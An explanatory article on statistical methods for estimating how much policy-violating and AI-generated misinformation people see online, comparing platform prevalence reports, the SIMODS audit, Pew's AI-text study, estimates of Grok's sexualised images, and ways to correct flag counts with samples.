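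Pinterest reduces the cost by sampling more heavily from content that is likely to violate its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company has run daily for over a year. The system samples from all items viewed at least once that day. Pinterest's safety software gives items a risk score, and each item's chance of being drawn is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score. New items without a score get a typical one, and a small constant keeps every item's chance above zero.

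A raw percentage from this sample would be far too high, so the estimator divides by the probability of selection:

estimated prevalence = Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

The sums run over the sampled items. C is an item's views, Y is 1 if it breaks the rules and 0 if not, and p is its probability of selection in a single draw. Since p is proportional to views times risk score, the views cancel, and each sampled item's weight is effectively 1 divided by its risk score.

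For example, suppose that 1% of views go to items with a risk score of 0.99 and the other 99% go to items with a score of 0.01. On average, half of the draws will then come from each group. If 5% of views in the high-risk group are violations and none of the others are, the true prevalence is 0.05%.

In a sample of 2,000 items, reviewers would find about 50 violations among the 1,000 high-risk items, or 2.5% of the full sample. Each low-risk item has 99 times the weight of a high-risk one, so the estimated prevalence is 50 / (1,000 + 1,000 × 99) = 0.05%. The interval is about ±28% of the estimate. A simple random sample would need roughly 95,000 views to be as precise, and 2,000 random views would contain one violation on average.

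This method is weakest when the risk software misses a violation. If just one of the 1,000 low-risk items broke the rules, its weight of 99 would raise the estimate to 0.15%. Pinterest therefore checks whether a few heavily weighted items dominate a day's estimate, and asks experts to review them before accepting a sudden rise.

Relying too heavily on the risk score makes this problem worse. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that sampling by views multiplied by the risk score made the interval about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the original score, because a few items then had very large weights.

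A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In simulations, making the scores much less informative widened the interval by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value. On Pinterest, using the score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, depending on the policy.

### Labels from language models

A language model labels the sampled items using instructions that Pinterest's policy experts have reviewed. Before the company adopts a new metric, it compares the model's results with the majority verdict of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people check a random part of each day's sample. The system labels more than a million items a day, at about 5% of the cost of human review.

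Dobi and colleagues compared several models with a single trained reviewer, using experts' verdicts as the standard. For one policy, the best model caught four percentage points more of the violations than the reviewer did, and the worst caught 14 points less. A majority vote of three model verdicts came within five points of the reviewer. A platform that switched models without checking for such differences could therefore report a large change in prevalence even if users saw the same content as before.

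False alarms matter even more because the content is rare. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would nearly double the estimate. Pinterest normally reports uncorrected figures, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

The test sets can't supply that rate. For one policy, the majority vote of three models had a false-alarm rate 2.7 percentage points below the single reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless test items. At that error rate, false alarms would far outnumber harmful items if the prevalence were 0.1%. The test items were presumably harder to judge than everyday content, so human checks on the daily sample are essential.

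Pinterest's paper also reports that, across policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Outsiders can copy the method, but they can't use the results because the company keeps its prevalence levels confidential.

One sample can provide separate estimates for different countries, parts of the site or ages of content. It could also provide an estimate of the share of violating items that are AI-generated, if the model recorded this for each one. That would need little extra sampling, but some labels would be wrong, since both people and models make mistakes when identifying AI-generated content.

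### What Meta, YouTube and Snap publish

Meta records a view when a post appears on someone's screen, or when someone clicks to enlarge a photo or video. Reviewers then judge the whole post, even if the person saw only part of it. Someone who saw only the first of ten pictures therefore counts as having viewed a violation if the tenth breaks the rules.

Meta also oversamples places where a violation is more common, such as groups. The places it samples account for more than 90% of views on Facebook and Instagram, but it doesn't sample all of them for every kind of violation. Two people may judge the same item, with a third settling any disagreement.

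Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives these recent changes:

| Violation | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Meta attributes the fall in nudity to language models that helped it enforce its rules, and the rise in violent content to real-world events.

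But prevalence series have breaks too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* says that nudity appeared to increase on Instagram because the company had improved its measurement, with no real increase in views. Prevalence rose for several kinds of violation in the next quarter, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* attributes this largely to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* then announced that the next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence. If Meta made that switch between the periods shown in the table's two columns, some of the change in nudity could come from the new method.

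YouTube and Snap each publish a "violative view rate", the share of views that go to content breaking their rules. When YouTube introduced the measure in 2021, it put the rate for the last quarter of 2020 at 0.16–0.18%. These rates combine all kinds of violations, so they aren't comparable with Meta's figures for single policies.

The accounting firm EY examined Meta's enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that the figures were fairly stated. Such an audit tests whether a company calculated its figures as it said it did, not whether its rules cover everything that people would call harmful.

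None of these figures isolates AI-generated content. Meta sorts violating content by the rule it breaks, so an AI-generated nude image counts as nudity. Its figures leave out misleading AI-generated videos that break no rule. To estimate how much misleading content people see, researchers have to run their own audit.

### The SIMODS audit

The most ambitious independent attempt to estimate prevalence is SIMODS, Science Feedback's project in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Its second round covered six platforms in October 2025. The researchers searched for about 100 keywords in each language and collected roughly 3.3 million posts, which had 18 billion views in total.

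The researchers took up to 20,000 posts per platform and language and used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove irrelevant ones. From the rest, they drew samples large enough to leave about 500 relevant posts per platform and country. A post's chance of selection was proportional to its views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be sampled as one with 10,000. Because the selection already accounted for views, each sampled post counted equally.

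One fact-checker in each country judged every post, and a second independently judged a fifth of them. The two agreed on 85% of the posts they both judged and settled the rest by discussion. To calculate the intervals, the researchers redrew the sample 1,000 times by computer, each time changing the first fact-checker's labels at the same rate as discussion had changed them.

| Platform | Misinformation | 95% interval | With borderline and abusive content |
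|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 22.6–27.5% | 43.2% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 13.2–16.8% | 33.6% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 10.6–13.9% | 27.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 9.0–12.2% | 31.8% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 6.5–9.2% | 16.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0.5–1.5% | 4.1% |

For the misinformation column, Science Feedback divides misinformation posts by the sum of misinformation posts, credible posts and posts that can't be verified, such as opinions. It leaves out borderline and abusive posts. If they were in the denominator, TikTok's figure would be about 19%, and AI-generated misinformation would make up about 4.5% of relevant content there instead of 6%.

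The 25% figure for TikTok also gives the four national samples equal weight, although France has more than ten times as many people as Slovakia. Prevalence was about 39% in France and 17% in Spain, so the average can differ from the share of all TikTok views in the four countries combined.

View-weighting may also have underrepresented the most-viewed posts. The roughly 2,000 TikTok posts in the sample had 604 million views, about a quarter of the views in the whole TikTok collection. If each post could enter a country's sample only once, a post with 5% of all views would have filled one of 500 places instead of the 25 its views would justify.

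### How keywords shape the pool

The larger problem is how the keywords for the pool were chosen. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "Zelensky" or "migrants". The other half were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or closely linked to misinformation, such as "climate scam". Fact-checkers dropped terms from this second half if the first 20 search results contained no viral misinformation. They had good reason to want searches that found misinformation, but this rule favours words that bring in misleading posts.

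Suppose misinformation makes up 10% of views of posts found with neutral keywords and 40% of views of posts found with the other keywords. If each group supplies half of the views in the pool, the estimate is 25%. But if the second group accounts for only a fifth of what people see on these topics, actual prevalence is 16%. The lists balance the number of keywords, not the number of posts or views, so either group could account for more of the actual views.

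Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, tested how much the results depended on the choice of keywords. Using data from the project's first round, in March and April 2025, they repeatedly drew a new list at random from the existing keywords, so that some appeared twice and others not at all, and recalculated prevalence each time.

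The estimate for TikTok was about 20% either way, but its interval widened from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5%. The interval for X widened from 7.3–10.4% to 5.9–14.0%. The intervals for Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn barely changed, but only because the researchers had no record of which keyword had returned each post on those platforms.

The October intervals in the table don't include this uncertainty. If TikTok's interval widened by the same factor as in the first round, it would run from roughly 18% to 32%. Even the wider interval wouldn't account for an overall tilt towards misinformation in the words themselves, because every redrawn list comes from the same 100 or so words.

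By comparison, disagreement between fact-checkers widened the intervals only slightly, though it changed some estimates. In the first round, correcting for the first fact-checker's errors raised the estimate for Facebook in France from 16.0% to 21.3%.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also calculated misinformation as a share of all the posts that fact-checkers had judged, including irrelevant ones, such as recipes and sport, that had passed the keyword filter. This lowers TikTok's figure for spring 2025 from 20.1% to 11.2%. Both figures are valid, but neither covers TikTok videos that match no keyword.

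### Comparing the two rounds

Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) reported on the first round. Between that round and October, prevalence rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube. It stayed broadly stable on the other platforms.

The project used the same keyword approach in both rounds, so some of the keyword error should cancel out when they are compared. But TikTok and YouTube were also the two platforms that first gave the researchers access to their research interfaces for the second round. Posts collected that way could differ from those found by imitating an ordinary user's search. I wouldn't treat the rise as established until a third round repeats the October method.

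The ranking is more reliable, at least for the top and bottom platforms. TikTok had the highest prevalence and LinkedIn the lowest in both rounds, and this remained true when Amarasinghe and colleagues varied the keywords and corrected the labels.

No third round seems to have followed yet. In July 2026, the Lithuanian news site Lrytas still called the October results the newest SIMODS study (*„TikTok“ ir „YouTube“ plinta pavojinga naujovė*). The project had funding for 18 months, and Science Feedback has called for a permanent monitoring panel to continue the work.

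### AI-generated content in the sample

Fact-checkers judged by eye whether the images and videos in misleading posts were AI-generated, so the audit has the errors of human judgement described earlier. The relevance filter may also have removed some synthetic videos, because for TikTok and YouTube it used a language model to assess transcripts, which contain very little information when a clip has music and no speech.

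The audit's figures on labelling need careful reading. According to Science Feedback, 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation carried a visible label saying it was AI-generated. It then gives 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube, and its wording suggests that these are separate rates for each platform.

The Facebook figure can't be a rate. The sample included about 2,000 relevant Facebook posts. At most 15% of them were misinformation, and 7% of those were AI-generated. That makes at most about 21 posts, so a single labelled post would be at least about 5% of them.

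The three percentages make sense as shares of all AI-generated misinformation in the sample. They add up to about 16.5% and fit 15, 2 and 1 labelled posts out of 109. TikTok's own labelling rate must then be higher than 14%. Judging by its prevalence and AI share, TikTok supplied somewhat more than half of the AI-generated items. Roughly a quarter of TikTok's AI-generated items therefore had a label, which is still low but well above what the report's wording implies.

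### Access to data

SIMODS used keywords because most platforms wouldn't supply random samples of posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access to public data for studying certain risks. In December 2024 the researchers asked all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language, but only LinkedIn provided one.

X rejected the researchers' first application in January 2025, saying the project didn't meet the law's requirements. By February 2026 it had not replied to an appeal or to a second application. The researchers used a commercial scraping tool instead. TikTok and YouTube opened their research interfaces, but researchers can only search by keyword or filter by date, so they can't draw a random sample.

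Meta offers a searchable library of public posts, but the data that researchers can download leave out smaller accounts. To be included, a Facebook page needs at least 15,000 likes or followers, and a personal profile needs a verified badge and 25,000 followers. An Instagram account needs either a badge or 25,000 followers. If AI-generated misinformation tends to come from smaller accounts on Meta's platforms, as it does on X, these thresholds will lower the measured AI share.

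Even with a random sample of posts, researchers would have trouble estimating prevalence in a single country, because public view counts usually combine viewers from all countries. For example, most of a Spanish health video's weight in the estimate may come from viewers in Latin America. Platforms can use their logs to sample views by country, as Pinterest does, but outside researchers can't do this without the platforms' help.

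### Samples judged by software

Software can classify far more items than fact-checkers can, which makes large random samples practical. The US-based Pew Research Center used software to estimate how many webpages contain AI-written text. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web that the non-profit archive Common Crawl took between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted any page that scored at least 0.2 as containing AI-written text.

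In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing. With a sample of 10,000 pages, the sampling error is only about 0.6 percentage points in either direction, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detector.

The detector flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, the years before ChatGPT, when hardly any pages could have been AI-written. Its false-alarm rate was therefore probably about 1%. At that rate, the true share of AI-written pages in July 2026 would be about 10% if the detector catches 90% of them and about 15% if it catches 60%. False alarms therefore make little difference to the headline figure, but missed pages could make it much too low.

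When a group of pages contains little AI text, false positives can account for all the pages the detector flags. In early 2026 it flagged 0.8% of .gov pages, about five of the 669 sampled. That is close enough to its false positive rate that the true share could be zero. It flagged 9.4% of .com pages, which is too many for errors at that rate to explain.

Pew Research Center also tested 62,370 of the pages with a commercial detector from the same company. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but agreement was bound to be high because both classified most pages as human-written. Pew reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, which implies that slightly less than half of the pages flagged by at least one detector were flagged by both. The detectors were much closer on the overall percentage of pages flagged, because many of their disagreements cancelled out. The method is therefore suited to tracking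 a total, but not to deciding who wrote a particular page.

Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI writing. Only 10% to 15% of pages have a date in their code, and these aren't a random selection. News articles and blog posts probably have dates more often than product pages do. The 35% is an estimate for recent dated pages, so it could be too high or too low for recent pages in general.

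Pew's study measures how common AI writing is, whether or not it does harm, so a shop's product description counts as much as a fake news story. Each page counts once, however many people read it, and the study under-represents pages behind a login or paywall. The 10% therefore can't be compared with SIMODS's percentages, which are weighted by views and cover only misleading posts on social media.

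A similar survey of images on X is much more exposed to detector error. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Politics*, ran detection software on images from posts about the 2024 US presidential election, and it classed about 12% as AI-generated.

Suppose the software catches 60% of AI-generated images. The true share is then about 19% if it wrongly flags 1% of real images, about 13% if it wrongly flags 5%, and 4% if it wrongly flags 10%. The specialised detectors tested in *The Synthetic Media Shift* wrongly flagged between 25% and 30% of real photos from X. At those rates, a detector would flag more than 12% of images even if none were AI-generated, so the estimate is sound only if the detector did much better on election images.

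Pew could estimate false alarms from pages that predate ChatGPT. A study of election images could do the same with pictures posted on X before 2021, if they were similar in style and quality to the election images. It would still need a separate test for missed fakes, using images from generators in use in 2024.

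## Flag-based and sampled estimates compared

SIMODS has measured the AI share of misinformation only once, in October 2025, so that month offers the best comparison with flags. In EDMO's network, 12% of that month's fact-checks concerned AI-generated content. The AI shares in Science Feedback's sample range from zero on LinkedIn to 24% on TikTok:

| Platform | AI share of misinformation | Prevalence of misinformation | Prevalence of AI-generated misinformation | AI-generated posts in the sample (estimate) |
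|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 24% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 91 |
| YouTube | 19% | 12.3% | 2.3% | 39 |
| Facebook | 7% | 14.9% | 1.0% | 16 |
| X | 4.4% | 10.6% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Instagram | 2.6% | 7.7% | 0.2% | 4 |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 0 |

The third percentage is the product of the first two. Like the prevalence of misinformation, it covers only the project's five topics and excludes borderline and abusive posts from the denominator.

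Mistaking the AI-generated share of misinformation for the prevalence of AI-generated misinformation overstates that prevalence by a factor of about four on TikTok, nine on X and 13 on Instagram. The factor is 1 divided by the prevalence of all misinformation, so the error is largest where misinformation is rarest. The prevalence of all misinformation is also a poor guide to the prevalence of AI-generated misinformation, since Facebook had more misinformation than YouTube but less than half as much that was AI-generated.

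The AI-generated posts in the sample had about 34 million views in total, 69% of them on TikTok and 23% on YouTube. This figure covers only the sampled posts, so AI-generated misinformation as a whole must have had many more views.

### Seven posts on X

Science Feedback doesn't give the number of AI-generated posts, but its percentages allow an estimate. On X, fact-checkers judged about 2,000 relevant posts and classed 31.8% as misinformation, borderline or abusive, which leaves about 1,364 credible or unverifiable posts. If the 10.6% misinformation rate is a share of only the misinformation, credible and unverifiable posts, there were about 162 misinformation posts. An AI share of 4.4% would be about seven of them.

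With seven out of 162, the 95% interval runs from roughly 2% to 9%, which doesn't account for the choice of keywords or for fakes that the fact-checkers missed. The true count may be lower than seven, because the table implies nearly 160 AI-generated posts across all platforms, while Science Feedback's percentages for labelled posts fit a total of about 109. If the lower total is right, X had about five.

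LinkedIn's zero is even weaker evidence. The sample contained only about 20 misinformation posts from LinkedIn, so the true share of AI-generated posts among misinformation there could be as high as 15%.

### Fact-checks and the European sample

Comparing the sample with EDMO's 12% requires combining the platforms' figures. Counting every misinformation post in the sample once gives an AI share of about 14%. Weighting each platform by its views in the project's whole collection gives about 15%.

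These figures are close to 12%, but they cover different content. EDMO's count includes AI-generated videos of the Louvre theft and of animal rescues, which fall outside SIMODS's five topics. Most of the AI-generated misinformation that SIMODS found on TikTok and YouTube was about health.

The units and countries differ too. EDMO counts articles by organisations from across the EU, while SIMODS weights posts by views and gives its four countries equal weight.

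Different standards of judgement probably explain less of the gap, since three of the organisations that judged posts for SIMODS (Newtral, Demagog SK and Pravda) also contributed to EDMO's October count.

The comparison can't show whether fact-checkers favour AI-generated content, because EDMO's brief doesn't break down its count by platform. If the fact-checked posts came equally from Facebook and X, the expected AI share based on the sample would be about 6%, half of EDMO's 12%. If they came equally from TikTok and YouTube, the expected share would be about 22%, and EDMO's figure would be little more than half of that.

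The dates don't match exactly either. SIMODS included YouTube videos, and apparently TikTok videos, from as early as July 2025. Some of these came out before Sora 2, so the sampled AI share may be lower than it would be for videos published in October.

### Community Notes and the sample on X

On X, the AI share seems to be much higher in Community Notes than in the sample. *The Synthetic Media Shift* charts monthly note counts but gives AI shares only for its whole period, January 2021 to January 2026. Those shares are 16.3% for images and 12.8% for videos, about three to four times the sampled 4.4%. The October 2025 shares were probably higher than these averages, since AI-generated content had been rising and Sora 2 had just come out.

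Most of this gap comes from their different denominators. SIMODS includes misleading text posts, whereas CONVEX includes only notes that mention an image or video. According to the supplement to *The Synthetic Media Shift*, 112,629 notes contained a word for an image and 133,682 contained a word for a video. Together these are at most 14% of the 1.8 million notes that called a post misleading.

If 16.3% of the first group and 12.8% of the second concerned AI-generated media, as in the final dataset, that would be about 35,500 notes, or 2% of all notes that called a post misleading. Including text posts in the total would therefore lower the AI share from Community Notes from three or four times the sampled figure to less than half of it.

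The 2% figure is rough because notes that contain both kinds of word are counted twice, and some notes about AI-generated media contain neither. The period also includes two years when few people could make convincing fakes.

The 7.3% share of AI-generated posts that Drolsbach and colleagues found among posts with displayed notes is a better match for SIMODS because it includes posts without media. Two further adjustments make the figures more comparable, but have opposite effects. Excluding entertainment, as SIMODS does, lowers the share to about 6.7%, because entertainment was more common among the AI-generated posts. Weighting posts by views, as SIMODS also does, gives a higher share of about 10%.

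Even so, the sample is too small to establish that notes over-represent AI-generated posts. If 7.3% and 4.4% were exact and described the same pool, an AI-generated post would be 1.7 times as likely as another misleading post to get a displayed note (k = 1.7). But k would be 0.8 if the sampled share were 9%, the top of its interval, and 3.9 if it were 2%, the bottom. The notes also come from X users around the world and date from January 2023 to January 2025, so differences in place and time could account for some of the gap.

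A comparison with Community Notes doesn't apply to fact-checks, because the two systems cover mostly different posts. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* examined 894 posts on X that fact-checkers in 22 countries had found misleading around the 2024 European elections. Of these, 11.7% had a Community Note or another warning label, 19.5% had disappeared from the platform, and the other 68.8% showed no sign of action.

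### Health, Ukraine and immigration

Fact-checks differ from the sample more in topic than in overall AI share. In October 2025, EDMO reported a figure for COVID-19 but not for health, so the health comparison uses fact-checks from 11 months later, in EDMO's September 2026 report.

| Topic | Sampled misinformation, October 2025 | Fact-checks, October 2025 | Fact-checks, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
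| Health, including COVID-19 | 43% | – | 10% |
| War in Ukraine | 23% | 6% | 9% |
| Immigration | 8% | 8% | 14% |
| Climate change | 6% | 4% | 4% |

In September 2026, health alone accounted for 9% of fact-checks, and COVID-19 for another 2%. Together they make up 10% after rounding.

The percentages in the sample are necessarily higher, because SIMODS searched for only five topics, while fact-checkers cover all topics. Comparing one topic with another avoids this problem. In October 2025, the sample contained three times as much misinformation about Ukraine as about immigration, while fact-checkers published fewer articles about Ukraine than about immigration. The equal weight given to Poland and Slovakia, which both border Ukraine, may explain part of this difference.

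Health is better compared with climate change than with immigration, which was still unusually prominent in September 2026 after the events in Ceuta. The sample had nearly seven times as much misinformation about health as about climate change, but fact-checkers published just under three times as many articles about health as about climate change. The most common misleading message in the whole sample was that diet or natural remedies can treat major diseases. Such claims rarely become news, so checking them is less urgent.

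Health made up 57% of AI-generated misinformation on TikTok and 61% on YouTube. If fact-checkers neglect health, they will underestimate the AI share on TikTok, but only slightly. About half of all misinformation there was about health, so the AI share was about 27% for health and 21% for other topics. If health made up only 10% of TikTok misinformation, the overall AI share would fall from 24% to about 21%.

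Health misinformation does not always involve AI. On Instagram, about 80% of misinformation concerned health, yet the AI share was only 2.6%. The AI share seems to depend more on the platform, especially how much video it carries, than on the topic.

The choice of topics has a larger effect on what AI-generated misinformation appears to be about. On X, only 4% of AI-generated posts with displayed notes concerned health. Someone who relied on those notes might worry about fake pictures of celebrities and politicians and overlook the fake doctors on TikTok and YouTube.

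Studying health notes separately doesn't necessarily solve this. *Beyond the Crowd* collected 30,791 English-language notes on health posts up to August 2025, but kept only posts with a health claim in their text, so it could have left out a video in which an AI-generated doctor speaks the claim aloud.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photos with Grok, including by removing people's clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, so outside researchers could sample harmful images directly, without waiting for users to report them.

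The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8, according to The Independent. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about 3 million sexualised images in total.

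In *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The newspaper used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, and people then checked a selection of the results.

Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a third estimate, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who analysed one day of Grok's images.

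| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 11 days | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 3.0 million | 11,400 |
| The New York Times | 9 days | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | 8,300 |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 160,000 | 6,700 |

The highest hourly rate is only 1.7 times the lowest, although the estimates cover different days and use different definitions. With 20,000 images, sampling error is less than one percentage point in either direction, so it explains almost none of the gap between 65% and 41%.

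CCDH's definition of "sexualised" was broad enough to include people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH also didn't assess whether the people shown had consented. The 3 million is therefore not an estimate of non-consensual images. The 65% is the sexualised share of images made by Grok, not of all images on X. None of the three estimates measures how many people saw the images.

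The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter far more, because software that wrongly flagged 0.5% of the images would produce about 100 false alarms. The estimate therefore depends on how carefully people checked the images the software flagged.

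Complaints barely reflected this scale. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, reported an increase "from almost none to several reports" over a couple of weeks. On January 9, Ofcom, its UK counterpart, asked eSafety what more those reports could show, including about non-consensual intimate images, according to emails eSafety (2026) released. By then, Grok had made nearly all of the 4.6 million images in CCDH's pool.

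The flag probability may have been low. As a rough illustration, if 1% of CCDH's 3 million images showed people in Australia, and eSafety received ten reports, each about a different image, the probability would be one in 3,000. It would be higher for images that broke the law, since many of the 3 million probably didn't. Some victims may have complained to X or the police instead.

### Private messages

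Private messages are much harder to sample than Grok's public posts. Outsiders can't draw them at random, so fact-checkers often rely on tiplines, where people forward messages they find suspicious. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite research that found little overlap between the users of different tiplines, and new users kept sending in content nobody had submitted before. The share of AI-generated content on one tipline may therefore be a poor estimate of the share on another, let alone in all private messages.

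Researchers could instead ask people to donate their messages, including those that nobody found suspicious. The resulting estimate wouldn't depend on anyone noticing a fake, though it would still depend on who agreed to take part and which conversations they shared.

### Whether flags follow trends

Even a biased count would be useful if it rose and fell with the amount of AI-generated misinformation. Whether it does depends on k. By the formula for the flagged AI share,

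AI-generated items per other item in the count = k × AI-generated items per other item in circulation

EDMO's count had 14 AI-related articles for every 100 others in October 2025 and 25 for every 100 in March 2026, an increase of about 80%. If k, the ratio in EDMO's count divided by the ratio in circulation, stayed the same, then the ratio in circulation also rose by about 80%. Alternatively, k rose by that much, or both changed. A second sample from March could have distinguished between these explanations, but SIMODS has no AI share for that month.

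Science Feedback writes that the AI shares it measured "indicate rapid growth", since such content barely existed a few years ago. AI-generated misinformation has clearly grown since then, but a single measurement can't show how fast it was growing in 2025.

There is some evidence that flags can pick up the start of a trend. Reports to eSafety rose when Grok began to produce sexualised images in large numbers. Notes on AI-generated videos jumped after Sora 2 came out, and EDMO reported a record AI share of fact-checks in the same month. But in each case, news coverage could have prompted people to look for fakes, so the agreement between notes and fact-checks isn't independent confirmation.

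Flags may be less reliable for measuring smaller changes. In October 2025, the share of fact-checks about Ukraine fell by three percentage points in a month, to 6%, while the mix of topics in SIMODS's samples stayed fairly stable between spring and October. Fact-checkers' attention may shift faster than what people see, though two samples six months apart could easily miss a brief change.

The Grok case could have provided a better test. X limited the feature to paying users on January 9 and added further restrictions on January 14, according to The Independent. Weekly samples of Grok's images through the end of January could have shown whether complaints fell along with the images, but CCDH's sample stops on January 8, the day before the first restriction.

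Repeating SIMODS would reveal a rise in the AI-generated share of misinformation more reliably on some platforms than on others. If the ratio of AI-generated to other misinformation rose on every platform by 80%, as it did in EDMO's count, TikTok's AI share would rise from 24% to about 36%, which would be easy to detect with a sample of the same size. On X, the share would rise from 4.4% to about 7.6%, or from seven posts to 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

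## Correcting flag counts with samples

A sample with seven AI-generated posts is too small to track a trend on X, and a much larger one would be expensive. Flags cost little to collect but miss an unknown number of posts. Researchers can combine the two, using the sample only to estimate the posts that flags miss.

### Judging the flagged posts and sampling the rest

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts in a month and flag 2,000 of them. Reviewers judge all 2,000 and find that 1,600 are harmful AI-generated content. They also judge a random sample of 10,000 of the 998,000 unflagged posts and find 20 more.

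missed posts = 998,000 × 20 / 10,000 ≈ 2,000

The 95% interval for the number of unflagged harmful posts is about 1,200 to 3,100. The estimated total is about 3,600 harmful posts, a prevalence of 0.36%. Users flagged 1,600 of them, or 44% (95% interval 34% to 57%).

Reviewers judged every flagged post, so all the sampling error here comes from the unflagged ones. Judging just 400 of the flagged posts would have added an error of only about 70 posts in either direction. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on unflagged posts. A second reviewer should also check the 20 harmful posts in the unflagged sample, since each one stands for about 100 others.

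The advantage over a simple random sample depends on what share of the harmful posts the flags catch. At 44%, the interval for the total is about a quarter narrower than the interval from 10,000 posts drawn from the whole pool. If flags caught 90%, it would be about two thirds narrower.

The same reviewers can estimate k, which is how many times as likely users are to flag a harmful item if it is AI-generated. Suppose 300 of the other flagged posts are harmful but not AI-generated, and the unflagged sample contains 17 such posts. Then about 1,700 such posts went unflagged, so users flagged 15% of all harmful posts that were not AI-generated, and k is about 3. AI-generated posts make up 84% of the harmful posts that users flagged but only 64% of all harmful posts. With so few cases in the sample, k could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 4.7, but this estimate is still better than an assumed value.

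Wei and colleagues tried this design on 1.7 million comments from news sites, which human annotators had already labelled for toxicity. A simple keyword filter removed 57,000 comments, of which 32,000 were toxic. Of the comments it left up, 4.1% were toxic. The filter therefore caught only 33% of the toxic comments, although it classified nearly 95% of all comments correctly. A sample large enough to measure the 4.1% to within a fifth of its value would put the share caught between 28.9% and 37.9%. Sorting the comments by a classifier's score and sampling separately within each group reduced the number of labels needed by up to half.

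They then estimated what share of personal attacks moderators had removed from six Reddit forums in December 2022, with results from 9.9% on r/politics to 83.6% on r/legaladvice. These are upper limits, because the researchers couldn't read the removed comments and had to assume that every one was a personal attack. Moderators on r/legaladvice also remove a lot of off-topic comments. If only a tenth of the removals there were personal attacks, moderators caught about a third of the attacks instead of 83.6%.

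Very rare content is harder to measure by sampling. At Facebook, software removes the most obvious violations and reviewers label a sample of what remains. For some policies, only one in 10,000 to 100,000 of the remaining items breaks the rules, according to *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021). Reviewers label about 1,000 items per policy per day, so on many days they find no violations. If the items were drawn purely at random and the violation rate were one in 100,000, a month of about 30,000 labels would contain an average of 0.3 violations.

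A common way to calculate an interval is to redraw the labelled sample many times by computer. This fails when the sample contains no violations, because no redrawn version contains any either and the interval is zero to zero. Torabi and colleagues instead group items by risk score and assume from the start that each group could contain some violations. Facebook then reports an upper limit, which can show that a problem is small but not whether flags caught most of it.

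### Applying one sample to later months

Labelling a new sample every month is expensive, so researchers often label one and reuse what they learn from it. Wu and Resnick call the two steps calibration and extrapolation. In calibration, people label a sample from a base period to show how a score relates to the truth. The score can come from a detector or simply record whether anyone flagged the post. In extrapolation, researchers have only the scores from a later period and must assume that part of the relationship still holds.

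One option is to assume a stable calibration curve, meaning that items with a given score are as likely to be harmful as before. The other is to assume stable class-conditional densities, meaning that harmful items and harmless items each receive the same mix of scores as before. Corrections for rater error that reuse an old sensitivity and specificity depend on the second assumption.

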